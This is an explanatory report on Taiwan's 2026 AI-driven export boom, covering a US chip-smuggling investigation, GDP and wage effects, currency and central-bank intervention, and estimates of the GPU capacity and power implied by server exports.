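The US Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation into whether Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that had bought Nvidia chips, and other companies broke export-control law. News reports drew attention to the investigation in November 2026. Nvidia is a witness in the case, not its target.

The Department of Justice (2026) described the Megaspeed investigation in a joint statement with the Commerce Department on 17 November. Commerce began investigating the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took charge of the criminal investigation. The statement announced no charges against Megaspeed.

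On the same day, 15 national security and AI policy specialists asked the department to investigate Nvidia itself, in a letter organised by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. They questioned whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after receiving evidence that those customers were sending chips to China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026). The letter does not show that Nvidia did anything wrong.

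The Justice Department has since sent Nvidia subpoenas for evidence. AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said prosecutors want Nvidia's help in building cases against alleged smugglers. The subpoenas concern both Megaspeed and Super Micro products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe*.

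The Super Micro case has closer links to Taiwan. A Taiwanese broker agreed to plead guilty to four counts in November, and one of the accused, a former head of Super Micro's Taiwanese business, remains at large. The company's co-founder, also accused, has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions from two House committees in private on 1 December. According to ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026), he said that Nvidia had obeyed all export-control laws and had not sold restricted chips to customers it believed would divert them to China. He added that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China.

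## What has the export boom done for Taiwan's economy, and who has gained?

Taiwan's economy was 14.39 percent larger in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after adjusting for inflation. The statistics office expects growth of 13.28 percent for the whole year, which would be the fastest since 1978, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand* (2026). Pay has risen much more slowly, and some industries have hardly grown.

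Exports enter GDP through a sum that adds up everything people, companies and the government spend on Taiwan's output:

GDP = private consumption + government consumption + investment + exports − imports

The GDP calculation subtracts imports because its other items, such as exports, include foreign goods. A server that sells abroad for US$4 million and contains US$2.5 million of imported parts therefore adds US$1.5 million to GDP. Exports also add to GDP indirectly, when companies build factories to meet foreign demand or when their workers and shareholders spend what they earn.

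Taiwan's economy grew 15.44 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 13.31 percent in the second (黃, *創48年新高！主計總處估今年經濟成長率「破13%」、明年人均GDP破5萬美元*, 2026). The Taiwan Institute of Economic Research (TIER), a research institute in Taipei, is a little more cautious about the full year than the statistics office. In November it estimated growth of 12.34 percent for 2026 and 6.45 percent for 2027 (EconoTimes, *TIER Raises Taiwan's 2026 GDP Estimate to 12.34% on AI Demand*, 2026). Most of the difference for 2026 comes from the fourth quarter, for which TIER expects 7.35 percent and the statistics office 10.42 percent. The official forecast for 2027 is 6.51 percent, close to TIER's. TIER attributes the 2027 slowdown to the comparison with a strong 2026.

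### Exports, investment and consumption

The table splits third-quarter growth by type of spending, using the statistics office's first estimate of 14.36 percent, as reported in 卡優新聞網's *前3季經濟成長14.22％ 近半世紀來最佳紀錄* (2026). The contribution from private consumption is total growth minus the other lines.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Real growth (percent) | Contribution to GDP growth (percentage points) |
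|---|---|---|
| Private consumption | 5.37 | 2.3 |
| Government consumption | 6.43 | 0.79 |
| Investment, including changes in stocks | 26.36 | 6.32 |
| Exports less imports | – | 4.94 |
| Total | | 14.36 |

The November revision barely changed this. It put net exports at 4.84 points and investment at 6.41.

Investment contributed more to growth than net exports did, which is surprising in an export boom. This is partly because of how the accounts treat imported equipment. If TSMC imports a machine for US$100 million, investment rises by US$100 million, net exports fall by the same amount, and GDP doesn't change until the machine starts making chips. Imports of capital equipment rose 58.72 percent in the third quarter, measured in Taiwan dollars. Imported memory chips stored in a Taiwanese warehouse have the same effect, because inventories count as investment. So the table overstates how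 much of the growth came from work on investment goods in Taiwan, and understates how much came from exports.

Net exports added nearly five percentage points to GDP growth, even though imports grew almost as fast as exports. In real terms, exports of goods and services grew 21.12 percent and imports grew 20.12 percent. Taiwan exports much more than it imports, so the gap widens when both grow by about a fifth.

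Real export growth was about half the 44.63 percent rise in the dollar value of goods exports because prices rose. But Taiwan's factories may have raised output by more than the export price index suggests. According to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's industrial production hits new high in August on strong AI demand* (2026), industrial production was more than 23 percent higher in August than a year earlier, while the price index implies that export volume grew only about 15 percent. The two measures needn't match, because production also includes goods sold in Taiwan or added to stock, but the gap is consistent with the index counting some improvements in servers as inflation.

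Consumption has also recovered. At the end of 2025, AmCham Taiwan's *Macroeconomic Brief* (2025) described domestic demand as weak outside the high-tech sector. In the third quarter of 2026, private consumption grew 5.5 percent, according to revised figures. But Taiwanese people's spending abroad grew 15.54 percent, much faster than their spending at home, which grew 4.85 percent. Money spent on a holiday in Japan counts as both consumption and an import, so it adds nothing to Taiwan's GDP.

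### Which industries grew

Manufacturing grew 21.39 percent in real terms in the third quarter, and finance and insurance grew 18.96 percent. Revenue at securities firms, which earn fees when people trade shares, rose 76.79 percent. Construction grew 4.32 percent, and hotels and restaurants only 1.49 percent.

Wholesale and retail trade grew 21.77 percent, slightly faster than manufacturing. Retail sales rose only 7.6 percent, so most of the growth must have come from wholesalers, probably including the dealers that supply electronic parts to manufacturers.

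### Pay

Average regular monthly pay rose 2.93 percent in the first nine months of 2026, or 0.98 percent after inflation, according to Newtalk's *受僱員工前9月月薪成長2.93% 創26年同期次高* (2026). Total pay, which adds bonuses and overtime, rose 2.6 percent after inflation, the largest increase for that period in 11 years.

That is good by Taiwan's recent standards but small compared with GDP growth of 14.36 percent over the same months. Even if the number of workers grew a little, most of the extra output must have gone to company profits.

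The gap between the two pay figures suggests that many of the gains came as bonuses. Bonuses, overtime and other irregular pay made up 21.1 percent of what employers spent on labour in 2025, the highest share on record (潘, 2026, *114年員工人均總報酬88.3萬 非經常性薪資比重創高*). Officials attributed the increase to larger year-end and performance bonuses at high-tech companies as their revenue grew. The official figure for regular pay excludes these bonuses, so it may barely change in a year when a chipmaker's engineers earn much more. Bonuses can also fall quickly if orders drop.

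A record 70.03 percent of employees earned less than the average regular wage in the first half of the year. Over the first nine months, the share was 69.97 percent. A majority below the average is normal, because a few very high salaries pull the average up. Tan Wen-ling, a statistics office official, said high earners had raised the share over the long term. She attributed the slight fall since June to students and new graduates taking low-paid jobs over the summer, which held the average down.

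Among full-time Taiwanese employees, however, the share earning less than the average has fallen for two years. Their median regular pay rose 3.36 percent to NT$41,120 a month, while the average rose 3.21 percent. Tan credited increases in the minimum wage and companies' willingness to raise pay. But these figures exclude the bonuses through which the boom reaches technology workers, so inequality in total pay could still be growing.

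A legislator complained that real pay had fallen for people aged 40 to 49 and for workers in hotels, restaurants and health care, according to 三立新聞網's *近68%受雇者薪水低於平均！李坤城揭中產薪資停滯 籲公布實質購買力* (2026). The head of the statistics office agreed to consider publishing how purchasing power has changed at each level of pay, which would settle much of the argument. Only 34.8 percent of companies raised pay in 2025, though that was the highest share in 25 years, according to 中央社's *114年34.8%廠商調薪寫25年新高 今年可望再創高* (2026).

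### Why so few people work in the industry that exports most

The two technology categories made up 83 percent of exports in October. The industries that make these goods have employed somewhat under a million people in recent years, roughly 8 percent of everyone in work, according to government labour surveys. If they employ about 900,000, technology exports in the first nine months of 2026 came to about US$580,000 per worker.

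Much of that money goes to foreign suppliers such as Nvidia and South Korean memory makers, and higher prices raise the value of exports without requiring extra workers.

Another reason chipmaking needs few workers is that machines do most of the work. TSMC had about 84,000 employees worldwide at the end of 2024. Even if it now has 100,000, its revenue in August alone was more than NT$5 million per employee. The average Taiwanese employee cost an employer NT$883,000 in all of 2025, including pay, insurance and pension contributions.

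TSMC's high sales per worker allow it to pay well, but they also mean that its sales create relatively few jobs. Most people in Taiwan can gain only indirectly, through technology workers' spending, through shares, or through the government.

### Profits, shares and the government's part

Chipmakers keep much more of their revenue as profit than server makers do. TSMC's net profit in 2024 was about 40 percent of its revenue. At that rate, its revenue from January to August 2026 would have yielded a profit of about NT$1.35 trillion, or more than US$40 billion.

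Much of the income from the export boom belongs to foreign investors. TSMC's profits count towards Taiwan's GDP because it earns them there, but foreign investors own most of its shares, so most of the dividends go abroad.

Taiwanese shareholders have still done very well. Taiwan's main share index reached a record in September, when its stock market ranked fourth in the world by value. In August, the statistics office forecast more consumer spending, citing rising share wealth and a stronger labour market, Focus Taiwan reported. These gains went mainly to people who already owned shares, and some were lost when technology shares fell around the world in late November. The value of foreign investors' holdings in Taiwan fell by about US$190 billion that month. Investors withdrew only about US$35 billion of that, and most of the rest must reflect lower share prices.

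The boom raises tax revenue, but some of the money arrives later. Anyone who sells shares pays a tax of 0.3 percent of the sale price, and heavy trading brings in money at once. Companies pay 20 percent tax on their profits, but they will settle much of the tax on their 2026 profits in 2027.

The government also plans a cash payment of NT$10,000 per person. 卡優新聞網's *經濟成長率大幅上調 今年破13％明年6.51％* (2026) reports that the payment is one reason the statistics office expects private consumption to grow 3 percent in 2027. Paying about 23 million people would cost around NT$230 billion, or US$7 billion. Each payment is about a quarter of a month's pay for an employee on the median regular wage. A flat, one-time payment helps people on low incomes more than rising share prices do, but it doesn't raise their regular earnings.

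### The rest of industry

Demand for AI has also benefited some of Taiwan's other manufacturers. Machinery exports rose 21.8 percent in the first ten months of 2026, to US$31.57 billion, as chipmakers and electronics companies around the world bought production and testing equipment (何, 2026, *臺灣機械出口前十月突破兆元 AI、半導體需求強勁推升*). Machinery exports are on course to pass their 2022 record of US$34.8 billion.

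Exports of machine tools, which cut and shape metal, fell 0.2 percent over the same months, to US$1.66 billion, though they were 18.5 percent higher in October than a year earlier. 何 attributes the decline partly to the exchange rate against the Japanese yen and the South Korean won.

The Taiwan dollar has fallen against the US dollar, but a machine-tool maker's ability to compete on price depends on how its currency moves compared with its competitors' currencies. Suppose a Japanese machine and a Taiwanese one each sell for US$100,000, and then the yen falls 10 percent against the US dollar while the Taiwan dollar falls 5 percent. The Japanese company can cut its price to US$90,000 and still receive as many yen as before, but the Taiwanese company can cut its price only to US$95,000 before it receives fewer Taiwan dollars. Anue reported that the yen was weak enough in August 2026 for the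 United States to join Japan in buying it.

Assessments of traditional industry differ. In January, the economic affairs ministry said that Chinese overproduction and weak world demand had hurt traditional companies in 2025, according to Taiwan News. TIER still saw weak demand outside AI in November 2026. But in October the statistics office said that exports other than electronics were growing by more than 10 percent and that traditional exports were recovering. Both views can be right, because oil and metal prices raised the value of non-technology exports, which also include machinery for chip factories. The total can therefore grow by a tenth while many companies see little improvement.

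### Export dollars and the Taiwan dollar

Foreign customers mostly pay Taiwan's exporters in US dollars. An exporter that needs Taiwan dollars for wages, taxes or local suppliers sells some of its US dollars to a bank. When exporters sell more US dollars than importers and investors want to buy, the Taiwan dollar rises. But it fell 2 percent between July and 21 October 2026, and further after that, even though the trade surplus was at a record.

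One reason is that exporters don't convert most of their money when they receive it. They brought US$55.6 billion into Taiwan through its banks in July, according to the central bank, but sold only US$1.1 billion of it for Taiwan dollars and kept the rest in foreign currency.

Exporters have good reasons to keep their receipts in US dollars. A server maker owes US dollars to its foreign suppliers, so converting its receipts into Taiwan dollars and back would incur fees and expose it to changes in the exchange rate. In July, importers paid US$42.3 billion of their US$47.1 billion in bills without using Taiwan dollars to buy foreign currency. Exporters also use their receipts to repay foreign-currency loans. US-dollar deposits have paid more interest than Taiwan-dollar deposits in recent years, which gives companies a reason to delay converting them, especially if they expect the Taiwan dollar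 to weaken.

In July, exporters sold US$1.1 billion for Taiwan dollars, while importers bought US$4.7 billion with Taiwan dollars. On those figures alone, trade was pushing the Taiwan dollar down. But the figures leave out a lot, because the central bank doesn't count US dollars that exporters deposit first and convert in a later month. The true sales are therefore larger, and their size isn't published.

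Much of Taiwan's export income doesn't pass through its banks, at least not straight away. From January to July, exporters brought home US$304.8 billion, while customs recorded exports of about US$492 billion. Companies may have left some of the difference in accounts abroad or used it to offset money they owed. Payments also lag behind shipments.

### What the central bank does

The central bank buys and sells US dollars to limit swings in the exchange rate. Buying them holds the Taiwan dollar down and adds to the bank's foreign exchange reserves, while selling them supports the Taiwan dollar and reduces the reserves. *Exchange reserves climb* (Hsu, 2026) defines these reserves as overseas assets that a central bank can readily use, such as foreign deposits and government securities.

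Taiwan's central bank has both bought and sold US dollars in 2026. In May it did both, and the effects cancelled out, according to Taipei Times' *Foreign exchange reserves grow more* (2026). In June it sold US dollars to limit the currency's rise, and reserves fell below US$600 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's forex reserves dip below US$600 billion on intervention* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *Forex reserves return to US$600 billion mark on market intervention* (2026) reports that in August it bought US dollars to stop the currency falling further. In October and November it was selling US dollars again.

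| End of month, 2026 | Reserves (US$ billion) | Change in the month (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| May | 605.1 | +2.6 |
| June | 597.2 | −7.9 |
| July | 594.3 | −2.9 |
| August | 601.9 | +7.6 |
| September | 600.7 | −1.2 |
| October | 596.4 | −4.3 |
| November | 589.6 | −6.8 |

Foreign investors caused the pressure on the Taiwan dollar in the autumn. They took a net US$28 billion out of Taiwan in October, then a monthly record (黃, 2026, *央行出手穩匯！10月外匯存底縮水43億美元 降至5,964億美元*). That almost equaled the month's trade surplus of US$27.9 billion. If exporters had converted the whole surplus into Taiwan dollars, they would have supplied nearly all the US dollars the investors wanted. They kept most of it, so the central bank supplied some from its reserves.

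In November, foreign investors took out about US$35 billion, another record. According to 品傳媒's *11月外匯存底5,896.38億美元月減67.99億 外資匯出350億美元創單月新高* (2026), they sold about NT$1 trillion of Taiwanese shares, mostly late in the month, and also sent dividends and profits home. The central bank said reserves fell mainly because it sold US dollars. A stronger US dollar also reduced the value of its assets in other currencies, which offset nearly all the interest it earned that month.

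Reserves of US$589.6 billion are still the fourth largest in the world, so the fall is not an emergency. But foreign investors' shares, bonds and deposits in Taiwan were worth US$1,553 billion at the end of November, or 263 percent of the reserves. The central bank's reserves alone could not cover a mass withdrawal. Eugene Tsai, head of the bank's foreign exchange department, said that the market was closer to balance in early December and that exporters were selling more of their foreign currency.

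### Is the currency too low?

A weak Taiwan dollar makes imported fuel, food and computers more expensive for households, while exporters receive more Taiwan dollars for each sale. Critics see this as a transfer from ordinary people to companies that are already prospering. They can point to the record trade surplus and to August, when the central bank limited the currency's rise. The bank also built up part of its reserves by buying foreign currency over many years.

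The bank says it follows a "willow approach", letting the exchange rate follow the market's long-term direction and acting only when supply and demand are out of balance or the rate moves too sharply. Its recent actions support this. In October and November it spent reserves to keep the Taiwan dollar from falling further, rather than to hold it down. A sharp rise would also hurt Taiwan's life insurers, which hold large amounts of US-dollar assets but owe their customers Taiwan dollars.

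The weak currency accounts for only a small part of the rise in import prices, which were up by more than a quarter in October even in US dollars. Consumer prices have risen much less, and the statistics office expects inflation of 2.07 percent for 2026.

The central bank was selling US dollars in autumn 2026, which supports the Taiwan dollar, so the claim that it was suppressing the currency in late 2026 is wrong. The older complaint that years of buying US dollars have left the Taiwan dollar too cheap is more plausible, but one autumn of sales can neither prove nor disprove it.

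A stronger currency would also hurt some exporters much more than others. TSMC's margins are high enough to absorb a 10 percent rise, and server makers pay for most of their parts in US dollars. Machine-tool makers have thin margins and pay their workers and many of their suppliers in Taiwan dollars. Dutch disease is economists' term for this problem, in which one successful export industry raises a country's currency and makes its other exports uncompetitive. The name comes from the Netherlands' experience with natural gas. Keeping the Taiwan dollar low protects the weaker companies but makes imports more expensive for households.

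### Electricity

Chip factories run day and night and need power for air filtering and cooling as well as for the machines. TSMC alone has used about 8 to 10 percent of Taiwan's electricity in recent years. Its most advanced machines for printing circuits each draw roughly a megawatt, and newer chips generally take more steps to make, so each wafer needs more electricity.

Electricity demand is growing much more slowly than the 44 percent rise in exports, because much of that rise came from higher prices and foreign parts. Chipmakers' electricity use depends on the number and complexity of the chips they make in Taiwan. If TSMC uses 9 percent of Taiwan's electricity and its consumption rises 15 percent in a year, total demand rises by about 1.4 percent. The power company can manage that for one year, but it has to plan for many such years, and a new power station can take longer to build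 than a chip factory.

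## What do the exports show about AI computing capacity being built worldwide?

People who follow AI read Taiwan's trade figures as an early sign of how much computing capacity the world is adding. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI processors, and contract manufacturers assemble many of the servers in Taiwan, so much of the new hardware passes through Taiwanese customs on its way to a data centre. The figures also come out quickly. The finance ministry published August's exports on 9 September and September's on 8 October, while Nvidia and the big cloud companies report sales and spending only quarterly.

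Customs records the hardware's value in dollars, though, and computing capacity depends on how many chips are exported and how powerful they are. The research organisation Epoch AI faces the same problem when it estimates world sales of AI chips. To estimate how many chips Nvidia has sold, it splits the company's reported revenue among chip models and divides each model's share by an estimated price. A similar calculation works for Taiwan's exports.

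### From export dollars to chips and power

This estimate covers January to August 2026, the same months as the 44.2 percent figure. Most of the Nvidia racks exported from Taiwan in that period were Grace Blackwell models, so a single price range fits them reasonably well.

1. Start with the rough estimate of US$180 billion for exports of data-processing machines, which leaves out the graphics cards that customs classes as computer parts.
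2. Multiply by the share that went on AI servers, assumed here to be 50 to 80 percent.
3. Divide by the price of a rack. Epoch AI cites an estimate of US$3 million for the GB300, the later Grace Blackwell rack, and reports that Apple paid US$3.7 million to US$4 million. Morgan Stanley's figure is also about US$4 million.
4. Multiply by 72, the number of GPUs in each rack.
5. Multiply by the power each GPU needs. By Nvidia's specifications, a GPU in a GB300 rack draws up to about 1.4 kilowatts. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much as its AI chips, because of the other server parts, the network and the cooling.

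The AI share is the least certain of these numbers. MIC's forecast for 2027 implies that manufacturers will ship about 4.6 million AI servers worldwide in 2026. DIGITIMES's *產銷調查：供料限制箝制出貨力道 3Q26全球伺服器將季增2.8％* (2026) forecast that shipments of all servers would pass 5 million in the third quarter alone. AI servers are therefore probably about a quarter of the units, but they make up far more than a quarter of the value because each costs many times as much as an ordinary server. The exports also include laptops and disk drives, which is why the range for the AI share starts as low as 50 percent.

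DIGITIMES also found American cloud companies shifting some purchases from AI servers to CPU-based servers. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, need more ordinary computing and storage. The CPU-based servers are part of the demand for AI, but they contain no GPUs, so they don't belong in this estimate.

| January to August 2026 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-processing machines exported (US$ billion) | 180 | 180 | 180 |
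| AI share (percent) | 50 | 65 | 80 |
| AI servers exported (US$ billion) | 90 | 117 | 144 |
| Price of a rack (US$ million) | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Racks | 22,500 | 29,250 | 48,000 |
| GPUs (million) | 1.6 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Power for the GPUs alone (megawatts) | 2,300 | 2,900 | 4,800 |
| Power for the whole data centre (megawatts) | 4,500 | 5,900 | 9,700 |

Taiwan exported servers with about 2.1 million GPUs in eight months, according to the central estimate. Running these servers at full load would require about 5,900 megawatts, roughly the output of six large nuclear reactors. The central estimate uses the higher rack price because memory became more expensive during 2026.

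### How the estimate compares with chip sales

Epoch AI measures computing capacity in "H100-equivalents". It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the same figure for Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A GPU in a GB300 rack counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the central estimate comes to 5.3 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 4.1 million to 8.6 million.

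In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that chip companies had sold more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* adds that these chips needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. Epoch AI later estimated that sales through the end of 2025 came to 20 million H100-equivalents. Taiwan's server exports from January to August 2026 would therefore have added about a quarter to that total.

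The central estimate is well short of what the world was buying. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's sales in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100-equivalents, or 65.5 percent of the total for the five companies it covers. Google was second with 976,000. The total was therefore about 4.5 million in three months, and at that rate it would be 12 million over eight months. The central estimate would cover only 44 percent of those sales, and less if sales kept growing after 2025, as they almost certainly did.

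Nvidia's accounts support the same conclusion. Its data-centre business took in US$131.4 billion from February to October 2025, or US$14.6 billion a month. Taiwan's exports of data-processing machines averaged roughly US$14 billion a month from January to August 2025. Even if all those machines had been AI servers full of Nvidia chips, their total price would have been slightly less than Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and a server's price also covers memory, assembly and other parts.

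Much of the world's AI hardware must therefore reach its buyers without leaving Taiwan as a finished server. Hsiao's US import figure of US$143.2 billion for the first half of 2026 supports this. It averages about US$24 billion a month, slightly more than the US$22.5 billion of data-processing machines that Taiwan was exporting to the whole world each month.

A good part of the gap exists because Taiwanese companies fill most of their orders for information and communication products from factories abroad. Taiwan's exports to Mexico more than tripled in August 2026, according to Focus Taiwan. This fits a rise in shipments of chips and boards to the server factories there, though the total covers all products.

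The estimate also treats every AI server as an Nvidia rack. But Google and Amazon design their own chips, and Google pays its supplier, Broadcom, a price that doesn't include Nvidia's profit. If US$4 million buys more computing power in a server with Google's chips than in an Nvidia rack, the estimate undercounts capacity for that reason too.

### Why not add the chips?

Adding exports of electronic components would reduce the undercount but introduce other errors. These exports came to about US$200 billion over the eight months and include the processors that Taiwan sends to assembly plants abroad. Some of those processors return to Taiwan on boards and leave again inside servers, so the sum would count them twice. It would also include memory, phone chips and many other chips that have nothing to do with AI servers. Leaving components out gives a figure that is too low, but at least the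 direction of the error is known.

Changing prices are a bigger problem for estimates of later months. ICT exports came to US$119.8 billion from August to October, according to ministry figures reported by Focus Taiwan, 黃 and 何. Assuming the same shares as before, about US$56 billion of that was AI servers. At US$4 million a rack, that would have bought about 14,000 racks, with a million GPUs in total. If all the racks had been Vera Rubin racks at Morgan Stanley's price of US$7.8 million, it would have bought only about 7,200, with 520,000 GPUs.

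The true number is somewhere in between, because the newer racks only began shipping in the third quarter. Fewer GPUs doesn't necessarily mean less computing power, since each Rubin GPU can do considerably more computation than a Blackwell one. But while the mix of racks is changing, nobody can convert a month's exports into a number of chips without knowing which racks the manufacturers shipped.

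### Shipped is not the same as running

Exported servers add to computing capacity only after buyers receive them, install and connect them, and find enough electricity to run them. Epoch AI estimated that by the end of 2025 chip companies had sold 20 million H100-equivalents, but only 16 million were in operation. That estimate assumes a delay of one quarter between sale and use, and a longer delay would mean that fewer were in operation. August's exports may therefore not add to working capacity until late in the year.

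Exports also don't show who uses the hardware. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter or less of the computing capacity then running. Google, Meta and many smaller users had most of the rest. A surge in exports is therefore weak evidence that any one developer is about to train a much larger model.

The estimates used for comparison are also uncertain. Epoch AI's ranges mostly extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Its revenue model estimated that 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs had been sold by October 2025, about 15 percent below Nvidia's figure of 3 million. Epoch AI has its best data on Nvidia and is less sure about Amazon's chips.

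### Growth is a better guide than the level

Trade data are more reliable for judging whether the build-out is speeding up than for judging its size. If the share of servers assembled abroad changes slowly, leaving those servers out lowers the estimate but affects its growth rate less. ICT exports in August, September and October together were 71 percent higher than in the same months of 2025. Combining three months removes most of the distortion from uneven deliveries, which produced growth rates of 42 percent in August and 103 percent in September.

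Factory output helps show how much of this growth is only higher prices, because the economic affairs ministry's production index is meant to measure quantities. *AI需求依舊火熱！10月工業生產年增29.8% 電腦電子產品業暴增130%* (黃, 2026) reports these October results, shown here beside the export figures for the nearest category.

| October 2026, year on year | Output (percent) | Export value (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Computers, electronic and optical products / ICT products | 130.6 | 72.9 |
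| Electronic components | 25.4 | 61.4 |
| Integrated circuits | 31.2 | 63.0 |

Output of computers and related products grew much faster in October than the value of ICT exports. The difference could reflect timing, because manufacturers may have finished servers in October and shipped them in November. But output also grew faster over the first ten months, rising 85.1 percent while ICT exports rose roughly 69 percent. The index probably counts a more powerful server as more output, which makes it better suited to measuring computing capacity than to counting machines. The industry also makes network switches and equipment for testing chips, so servers don't account for all of the growth.

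Chip output grew only about half as fast as the value of chip exports. Higher prices account for much of the difference, and foreign memory passing through Taiwan probably accounts for some of it. Exports of ICT products are therefore a better guide to how fast AI capacity is growing than exports of components, even though components had the larger increase in August.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's exports doubled to US$121.64 billion in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom* (2026). Chip exports more than tripled and accounted for about three-quarters of the increase.

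South Korea's export figures come out even sooner than Taiwan's, on the first day of the next month, but they are a poor measure of computing capacity. South Korea mainly sells memory, and memory prices rose so much that its chip exports could have tripled without any increase in the number of chips. Its computer exports, which rose 410.3 percent to US$7.13 billion in November, have the same problem. That rise came from solid-state drives for AI data centres, which are made mainly of flash memory.

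The Korean data are better evidence of what is causing the demand. In October, exports of mobile phones rose only 6.5 percent and those of display panels 23.6 percent, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's ICT exports log triple-digit growth in October* (2026). If people had been buying more of all electronics, phone and panel exports should have grown much more. This pattern is consistent with demand from AI servers, which need a lot of memory and storage but no phone screens.

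China's chip exports grew 137.1 percent by value in October, 何 reports, although the number of chips fell slightly. The average price of an exported chip must have more than doubled. Part of the increase could come from China selling a larger share of expensive chips, but the average price of its imported chips also rose 78.3 percent. South Korean companies make memory chips in China too, and these sell at the same high prices as the ones they make at home.

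Chinese exports of computer equipment rose 114.8 percent. Computer equipment and chips together contributed 13.6 points of China's 35.2 percent export growth, or nearly two-fifths. In Taiwan, the two technology categories contributed more than nine-tenths of export growth. China exports many other goods, and they contributed the remaining 21.6 points of its growth that month.

Some AI hardware adds to the world's computing capacity without appearing in any country's exports, such as a Huawei server that a Chinese data centre buys from a Chinese factory. Voronoi puts Huawei's AI chip sales at 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, about 3 percent of the total.

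### AI goods in world trade

The World Trade Organization (WTO) keeps a broader count of trade in what it calls "AI-enabling goods", such as semiconductors and servers. This trade rose 67 percent in the first half of 2026 and accounted for 47 percent of the growth in world goods trade, according to *WTO raises merchandise trade growth forecast to 3.9%* (Keaten, 2026). Its value had grown 16 percent in 2024 and 31 percent in 2025. The WTO's chief economist said its forecasters had expected growth to slow after such a strong year, as buyers got what they needed, but "this actually has not happened".

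The WTO raised its forecast for growth in world goods trade in 2026 from 1.9 to 3.9 percent, citing AI investment as one of the main reasons, even though war in the Middle East had disrupted energy shipments. In March, the WTO had attributed almost half of 2025's trade growth to AI-related investment and called its continued strength "a big question mark". A March summary by eTrade for all, a partnership led by the United Nations, put 2025 growth in AI-enabling goods at 21.9 percent. The later figure of 31 percent may reflect newer data or a different measure.

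AI-enabling goods, which made up nearly 17 percent of world trade by the end of 2025, include far more than AI hardware. *Taiwan ranks 12th globally in exports in 2025, best in 32 years* (Lu and Huang, 2026) puts world exports that year at US$26.3 trillion, so that share would be worth about US$4.4 trillion. Nvidia's data-centre revenue over nine months of 2025 was only about 3 percent of that amount. Most of the category must therefore be ordinary chips, computers and other electronics that would have sold without AI. Taiwan's two technology categories were worth at most about US$500 billion in 2025, roughly a ninth of the total for AI-enabling goods.

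Even so, the growth was concentrated in data-processing machines, as one would expect. In the United States, they supplied about three-quarters of the growth in goods imports in 2025, according to *AI-driven trade boom masks broader slowdown* (2026), published by SUFE, a university in Shanghai. In China, growth in the same category almost offset a net fall across all other imports.

The WTO's figures show that the world total grew 67 percent, and two of Taiwan's largest competitors in electronics were growing fast at the same time. Taiwan's surge therefore did not come mainly from winning business from other countries, a possibility that Taiwan's figures alone could not rule out.

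The growth in these countries' exports reflects both new capacity and higher prices. Taiwan's factories produced many more servers in 2026, while the value of chip exports from South Korea and China rose far faster than the number of chips. Computing capacity is therefore growing quickly, but more slowly than the combined dollar value of the exports, and buyers are paying much more for the memory in each machine.

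A jump in South Korean exports may even mean that capacity is growing more slowly than buyers want. DIGITIMES found that world server shipments grew only 3.8 percent from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, less than it had expected, because memory, CPUs and chip substrates were all scarce. Shipments to the large American cloud companies still rose 11.6 percent. Shipments by server brands fell 5.6 percent, partly because ordinary companies were less willing to pay the higher prices.

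## What could slow or reverse the growth?

Orders were still rising in autumn 2026. Foreign customers placed US$102.96 billion of orders with Taiwanese companies in August, US$114.21 billion in September and US$123.82 billion in October. 張 reports that October's orders were 78.3 percent higher than a year earlier and, after seasonal adjustment, 7.7 percent higher than September's.

In June, the Ministry of Economic Affairs was aiming for US$1 trillion of export orders for the year, according to 中央社's *經部：5月外銷訂單894億美元創次高 全年拚1兆美元* (2026). By September it thought US$1.1 trillion was possible, according to 卡優新聞網's *8月外銷訂單刷新高 首見單月破千億大關* (2026). Orders for the first ten months came to US$943.02 billion. If November and December only match October, the year's total will be about US$1.19 trillion.

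Orders are an early sign of exports, but customers can postpone or cancel them, and factories abroad fill about half. The growth also depends on a small number of companies. When the ministry asked companies in September about the month ahead, 7.8 percent expected more orders and 10.4 percent expected fewer (黃, 2026, *外銷訂單連20紅！9月狂接1,142億美元創新高 AI雙引擎年增逾7成*). Weighted by the value of their orders, the answers gave an index of 50.5, where 50 means no change. Orders then rose 8.4 percent, so a few large companies must have gained a lot.

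### How reliable are the official forecasts?

何 reports that the Ministry of Finance expects November exports of US$94.2 billion to US$96.7 billion and a 2026 total above US$900 billion. The table compares four earlier forecasts with the results. The August range is calculated from the ministry's forecast of 31 to 35 percent growth.

| Forecast | Expected (US$ billion) | Actual (US$ billion) | Actual compared with midpoint (percent) |
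|---|---|---|---|
| April exports | 70.0–73.5 | 67.62 | −5.8 |
| May exports | 67.8–70.9 | 78.48 | +13.2 |
| August exports | 76.6–78.9 | 82.40 | +6.0 |
| September orders | 106.0–109.1 | 114.21 | +6.2 |

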